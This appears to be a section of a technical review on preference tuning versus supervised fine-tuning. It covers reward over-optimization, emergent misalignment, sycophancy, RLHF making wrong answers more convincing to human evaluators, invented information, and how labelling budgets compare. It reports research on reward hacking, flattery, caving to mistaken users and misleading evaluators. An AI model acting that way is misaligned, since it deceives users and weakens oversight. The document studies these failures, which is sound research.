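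It is less clear how often ordinary demonstrations would cause this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the harmful directions in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from the documents did. Careless human writing may therefore be less dangerous than a consistent set of machine-written bad answers.

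The failure seems easy to reverse, although the evidence is disputed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with SFT on about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an equally quick recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. Their result comes from a different model, so it doesn't overturn the OpenAI finding, but it is a good reason to repeat the OpenAI experiment with matched lengths.

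Both teams tried to fix the problem with more SFT, so neither result shows whether preference optimization would work. Reinforcement learning can cause the same failure. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model had no bad demonstrations to copy and received only a score for each of its own answers, but it also began to misbehave on unrelated questions.

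## How do models tuned on preferences fail?

Preference optimization makes a model better at earning reward, so the model can also learn the reward's errors. Milder failures include longer answers, excessive headings and repetitive summaries. In more serious cases, answers get worse while their reward keeps rising, the model agrees with users who are wrong, or people accept more of its mistakes.

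### A wrong answer with a high score

In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the wrong answer a score of 3, above the excellent answer's 2. SFT doesn't use these scores, so the wrong answer keeps its share of 0.10. Preference optimization raises that share to 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.25. Lowering β weakens the KL penalty, which helped when the scores were right but here makes the wrong answer more likely.

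Quality falls from the start in this case because the wrong answer was already fairly common. If the overrated answer is rare, training can raise quality before lowering it. The table repeats the calculation with starting shares of 0.2 for the excellent answer, 0.799 for the adequate one and 0.001 for the wrong one. Their true rewards are still 2, 1 and −1.

| Training | Excellent | Adequate | Wrong | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
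|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

Training mostly replaces adequate answers with excellent ones as the penalty is lowered to β = 0.5. Below that, the wrong answer becomes increasingly common. The reward model's average score rises with each reduction in β, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the worst model in the table.

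### Quality that rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with human judges. They used PPO to train models against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labellers compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human ratings fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

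The word-overlap metric ROUGE was an even poorer target. When best-of-N selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from preference-trained models. These models weren't trained to maximise ROUGE, so a metric can become uninformative even when it isn't the training target.

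Measuring the whole curve with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimized language models against the smaller models. They then scored the results with the large one.

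They measured how far a tuned model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's true reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: true reward = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. Roughly, a reflects how much true reward early optimization brings, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. True reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance for best-of-N and about 2.7 times that distance for PPO, and further optimization leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

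Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They have less confidence in the PPO formula very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a later theoretical paper, notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use those results to calculate how many labels would make a given amount of training safe.

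The KL penalty was less protective than it is usually said to be. At a given distance from the starting model, PPO reached about the same true reward however strong the penalty was. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would have. This finding may depend heavily on the training settings used.

Ordinary noise can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. When optimization raises the score by one point, the true reward then rises on average by

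variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. The fraction can be small, but it is never negative, so more optimization would never make the answers worse. Quality can fall only if the errors have some other structure, such as being larger for unusual answers that the reward model never saw in training.

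The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. The substitute judge was a reward model built from the same family of language models as the reward models it was checking. If it shared a bias with them, such as scoring long answers too highly, the experiment would have counted exploiting that bias as real improvement.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit preference data. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs. They ran each method with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

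Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. With a weak KL constraint, most models peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and the smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of pushing them further and further apart, declined less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well. Adding a length penalty didn't prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length.

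Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the DPO loss constrains the model. The loss depends only on how the model's probabilities for the two answers in each stored pair have changed. Many models can fit the pairs equally well, and some put probability on poor answers that appear in no pair. PPO would at least generate such answers during training and have the reward model score them.

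Developers can't detect a decline in answer quality from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of preference pairs the model ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer therefore has to judge new answers at intervals during training, and a judge that shares the bias in the preference data may miss the decline.

### Agreeing with the user

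Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in ways the developer doesn't want, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and criticised it more when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

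All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in preference data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better written. A regression on these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, so when truth and the user's beliefs conflicted, a model could score well by following either.

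Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to create cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with being correct. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception over a brief correction 95% of the time. This probably overstates the bias, because the researchers used a related reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates, while people wrote the corrections without much detail. The reward model usually preferred corrections that included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

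Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Reinforcement learning did not remove it, though it should have if the reward model strongly penalised sycophancy.

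In the best-known case in a public product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in routine tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

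User ratings give a model more incentive to flatter than the comparisons used in most of the experiments covered so far. A hired labeller usually judges a reply written to someone else, but a user who presses thumbs-up may be rating a reply that flattered them.

### How much sycophancy comes earlier?

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models through SFT and DPO to the released assistants. They used multiple-choice questions, which let them read each model's probability for every option. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right.

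They separated two quantities that earlier studies usually combined. The lead is the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one before the claim, and the push is how much the claim reduces the lead. With a lead of 2, the model gives the correct answer about 7.4 times the probability of the wrong one. A push of 1.5 would leave the correct answer ahead in that case, but would put the wrong answer ahead if the lead were 1.

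Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model. A professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training rarely changed such rankings. In ten such comparisons across all the models and datasets, the order was the same for the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this influence isn't deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

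Later training made the leads two to twenty times larger, so the released models changed their answers less often, even when a claim influenced them just as strongly. A researcher who counted only changed answers would have concluded that training had made the models less sycophantic.

When the user instead objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, including those with a large lead. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers with the smallest leads and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest, depending on the model. If the user also named a wrong answer, the tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

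This caving first appeared at the SFT stage. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model caved most often, and DPO reduced the caving. In the OLMo 2 family, caving increased with SFT, again with DPO, and once more in the final model. Preference optimization can therefore reduce or increase caving, but caving can also arise without it. The researchers couldn't identify which part of the training data was responsible.

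The earlier work that Yao and colleagues review reaches different conclusions. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Another 2026 study found that giving in to users increased mainly at the preference stage. The results of Yao and colleagues come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so they may not hold for models that reason before answering. But the results are good evidence against blaming preference optimization for all sycophancy.

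### Approval without correctness

A more serious failure is that tuning can make a model more convincing when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT models with the same models after PPO on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests.

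The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. These evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more when they were right. They didn't know which model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval after PPO | Evaluators' error rate, SFT | Evaluators' error rate, PPO | Wrong outputs accepted, SFT | Wrong outputs accepted, PPO |
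|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes for both question-answering models and spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs, so they hadn't put in less effort. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, it improved, and people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones much less often. The flawed rewards therefore seem to have caused the problem, not PPO itself.

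This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in how developers measure success. In preference optimization, the flaw is usually in people's judgements or in the reward model's imitation of them. Reward hacking also happens in models trained on task rewards, such as the score from a set of software tests, where the flaw is in the tests.

A later check of Wen and colleagues' code casts doubt on their description of the setup as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 87% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. PPO could hardly have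 taught the model to answer correctly, because the model usually lacked the necessary information and the reward couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passages to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. PPO then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the wrong answers may have become more convincing as they became rarer.

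In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, the original researchers defended their design by arguing that shortening long inputs is common and that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have no time to check it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because labellers often can't verify what they are judging. But it means the study tested very weak supervision, and the original paper didn't tell readers that the reward models had no access to the passages.

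The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. The study shows that PPO can make errors harder to detect when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but not how often this happens in ordinary preference training.

### Made-up information

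Ouyang and colleagues had labellers check for made-up information on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text. InstructGPT, which was tuned on preferences, invented information less often than GPT-3 but more often than the SFT model. The comparison with SFT is surprising, because SFT can teach a model to state things it doesn't know, and preference optimization might be expected to reduce this problem.

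PPO may not be the cause, since the two models' training recipes were tuned separately. The result also applies only to tasks that supply a text. InstructGPT did much better than the SFT model on TruthfulQA, so a model can get better at avoiding popular misconceptions and still add unsupported details to a summary.

The effect of preference tuning on factual accuracy probably depends on whether the reward penalises false statements. It did in Kang and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, and PPO reduced false statements there. Labellers who can't check the facts provide a much weaker signal.

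Training can also make a model overconfident. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the released models typically gave their chosen option a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their actual accuracy. Both SFT and DPO increased the chosen answer's lead over the other options, but accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Preference optimization is therefore only part of the cause of this overconfidence, which makes a model's probabilities of little use for identifying wrong answers.

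## Which data is worth more for the same human effort?

Once a model has learned from a first batch of demonstrations, an hour spent comparing answers usually seems to improve it more than an hour spent writing them. The evidence is limited, because the best-known studies did not use equal hours of labelling for the two methods.

### The missing baseline

Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on their Reddit comparisons and could not afford to pay for as many hours of demonstrations, so they trained their SFT model on summaries that Reddit posters had written for free.

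We can roughly estimate how well demonstrations would have done with the same hours of labour. In the book experiment by Wu and colleagues, labellers made about three comparisons in the time it took to write one demonstration. At that rate, labellers could have written about 21,600 careful summaries in the time spent on the 64,832 Reddit comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 such summaries. By the Bradley–Terry formula, their model would have beaten the Reddit posters' summaries about 51% of the time, compared with 65% for the largest PPO model after correction for length. Four times as many summaries and a lower sampling temperature would have narrowed that gap, but nobody knows by how much.

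A full budget would also include the 320 GPU-days that PPO took for that model, since SFT needs far less computing.

Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added only about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers mostly collected one label per comparison so they could cover more summaries. Discarding the labels that labellers were less confident about made the reward model worse.

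InstructGPT has the same gap. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for PPO, which needed no human labels. The demonstrations and rankings took equal labour only if writing one answer took about 2.5 times as long as ranking a set of four to nine answers. If writing was quicker than that, the rankings took more labour. In either case, InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model includes the benefit of the additional labour spent on rankings.

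### Splitting a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fixed the total number of training examples and varied the split between demonstrations and preference pairs. They tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the total. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with smaller models from the same families, on four separate tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and school mathematics. They applied SFT first and then DPO. The study took more than 1,000 training runs.

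With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a mixture did better, and the best mixtures usually contained more preference pairs than demonstrations, often three times as many. On mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs) worked about as well as training on 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs), even though the larger set had more of both. Either the scores had already levelled off, or so much SFT left DPO with less to improve.

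For summarization, this still isn't the test that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford, because the demonstrations were again the Reddit posters' own summaries, while the pairs came from trained labellers. GPT-4o judged both the summaries and the helpful answers, and judge models may favour preference-trained models more than human judges do. The other two tasks are better evidence because their scores can be checked, but their training data came from language models, so we can learn little from them about human labour.

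### Starting without demonstrations

The budget experiments also tested DPO directly on the base model. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

To see how many demonstrations would solve it, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a budget of 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. They report that spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations improved results on mathematics tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

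The researchers then read 50 of the model's mathematics answers. The base model often replied with a bare number or phrase, even when prompted to work in steps. DPO alone encouraged some reasoning but did not teach the model the required format. When the model was trained on 1,000 demonstrations before DPO, it followed the format and got many more answers right. This fits the formula for the ideal tuned model, since the base model seldom wrote worked solutions for DPO to reweight. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the base model, helped slightly.

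WebGPT had a more extreme form of the problem. A base model can't use a text-based browser until it has seen which commands are valid, so no number of comparisons could have replaced the first demonstrations.

### From examples to hours

A demonstration and a comparison rarely take the same effort to produce, so counting examples is not a reliable way to compare effort. The estimates below come from different kinds of work, so only the ratios are worth comparing.

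| Kind of work | One demonstration | One comparison | Comparisons for the cost of one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries of book passages | – | – | About 3 |
| WebGPT answers with references | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| Published prices for human annotation | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 |

Raghavendra and colleagues took the prices for human work from two earlier papers. A dollar for 15 minutes of work would be $4 an hour, so these prices must be for much quicker tasks than WebGPT's demonstrations. The researchers also reran their budget calculation for mathematics and instruction following, varying the cost of a demonstration from a fifth to ten times that of a preference pair. After some initial SFT, spending most of the money on preferences was better unless demonstrations were much cheaper than preference pairs.

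Their budgets leave out the cost of prompts, which they assume are already available. But for the first InstructGPT models, labellers had to write the prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 requests in the form of instructions.

The book experiment looks more favourable to preferences when effort is measured in hours instead of examples. The 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons that matched 10,000 demonstrations took only about as much labeller time as 6,700 demonstrations, so comparisons were already more useful per hour of labelling at that point.

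WebGPT can't settle the question because much more time went into its comparisons than its demonstrations. At the average times Nakano and colleagues report, the demonstrations took about 1,600 hours and the comparisons about 3,600. In those 3,600 hours, the same contractors could have written over 14,000 demonstrations in addition to the existing 6,209.

### Making preference pairs from demonstrations

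A demonstration can also serve as one half of a preference pair. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses this to adapt a model to one person's writing. Its method, DITTO, starts with a short round of SFT on fewer than ten demonstrations. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DPO trains it with the person's text as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one. The model writes new answers for more pairs as training continues. In some pairs, the chosen response comes from a later version of the model and the rejected one from an earlier version, on the assumption that the model is improving.

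This makes it possible to compare SFT and preference optimization with exactly the same human effort. The researchers took seven texts by each of 20 authors, including emails, blog posts and news articles, and had GPT-4 judge which model's output was closer to the author's real writing. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails, then chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO and SFT both started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which could already follow instructions. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other methods.

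| Method | Authors' texts, judged by GPT-4 | Emails, judged by the participants |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same demonstrations | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 without demonstrations | 25.6% | 27.3% |

DITTO beat SFT by 12 to 13 points in both tests. The user study included only 32 direct comparisons between the two, but the researchers report that DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant.

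The gain may come less from the rejected answers than from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Pan and colleagues showed that DPO with the model's own fresh answers as the rejected ones comes close to SFT plus such a penalty. SFT easily overfits with seven examples, so the penalty could help a lot. One of Shaikh and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. When they kept replacing the reference model with the latest version, which weakens the penalty, DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 45.8%.

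To compare demonstrations with ordinary preference labels, one of the DITTO researchers wrote four demonstrations and then labelled 500 pairs of answers from the Mistral assistant. DPO on those 500 pairs performed far worse than DITTO with four demonstrations. Even when the pairs came from a model already tuned on the demonstrations, DPO would have needed more than 500 to match DITTO. A choice between two generic emails reveals little about how a particular person writes, because neither email resembles theirs. The test was small and covered only one person's writing, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

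For teaching a model a personal style, a few demonstrations can be worth far more than hundreds of comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three demonstrations. But the resulting model can become too narrow. Some of their models refused to write programs, giving replies such as "I have no idea how to write code."

### When a language model does the labelling

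Synthetic labels have made labour costs much less important. GPT-4o scoring for Tülu 3 cost $10,000, or under four cents for each of its 271,000 prompts. At $0.67 per human comparison, one comparison per prompt would have cost about $182,000. Geng and colleagues eliminated the scoring cost by pairing answers from two small models, which also cut the computation for generating the answers to about 6% of the original.

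The same price drop applies to demonstrations. At the rates Raghavendra and colleagues paid for their mathematics data, 20,000 demonstrations cost $46 and 20,000 preference pairs cost $22. Few developers would choose a training method to save $24. A stronger model that can judge answers can usually write them too. SFT on its answers may work very well, as it did when Karouzos and colleagues used a teacher model's news summaries.

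People are now more useful for checking the judge model than for supplying labels in bulk. A judge that is biased toward long answers will apply that bias to all 271,000 prompts. People could find the bias before training by making a few hundred careful comparisons, a small fraction of the work of labelling everything by hand.

### When judging is hard too

The argument for preferences is strongest when a good answer is hard to write but easy to recognise. Stiennon and colleagues expected their method to be most useful for tasks where good demonstrations take unusual skill or a lot of time. A reader may be able to tell which of two short stories is better without being able to write either. For tasks such as programming, tests can sometimes make judging even easier.

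Judging gets harder when the reader can't tell from the text whether an answer is right. WebGPT's contractors needed 10 minutes to compare two answers, two thirds of the time it took to research and write one. Their instructions covered reading both answers with their references, rating the sources and marking how well each claim was supported, although most of these steps were usually optional. Even then, the contractors judged only whether sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true.

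Comparisons also get harder as models improve. In the Reddit project, the best labellers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, which set an SFT model's summary against a poster's. The weakest labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same PPO model. If the researchers' choices are taken as correct, a label that is right 85% of the time carries about 0.39 bits of information, and one that is right 65% of the time carries about 0.07. About six of the harder labels would provide as much information as one of the easier ones, and each harder label probably takes longer to make.

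More labels can make up for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that most labellers share. If people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, another 10,000 comparisons will only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. An expert who writes a correct answer avoids this problem, so on such tasks an hour of the expert's time could be worth more than many hours of comparisons by people who can't check the answers.
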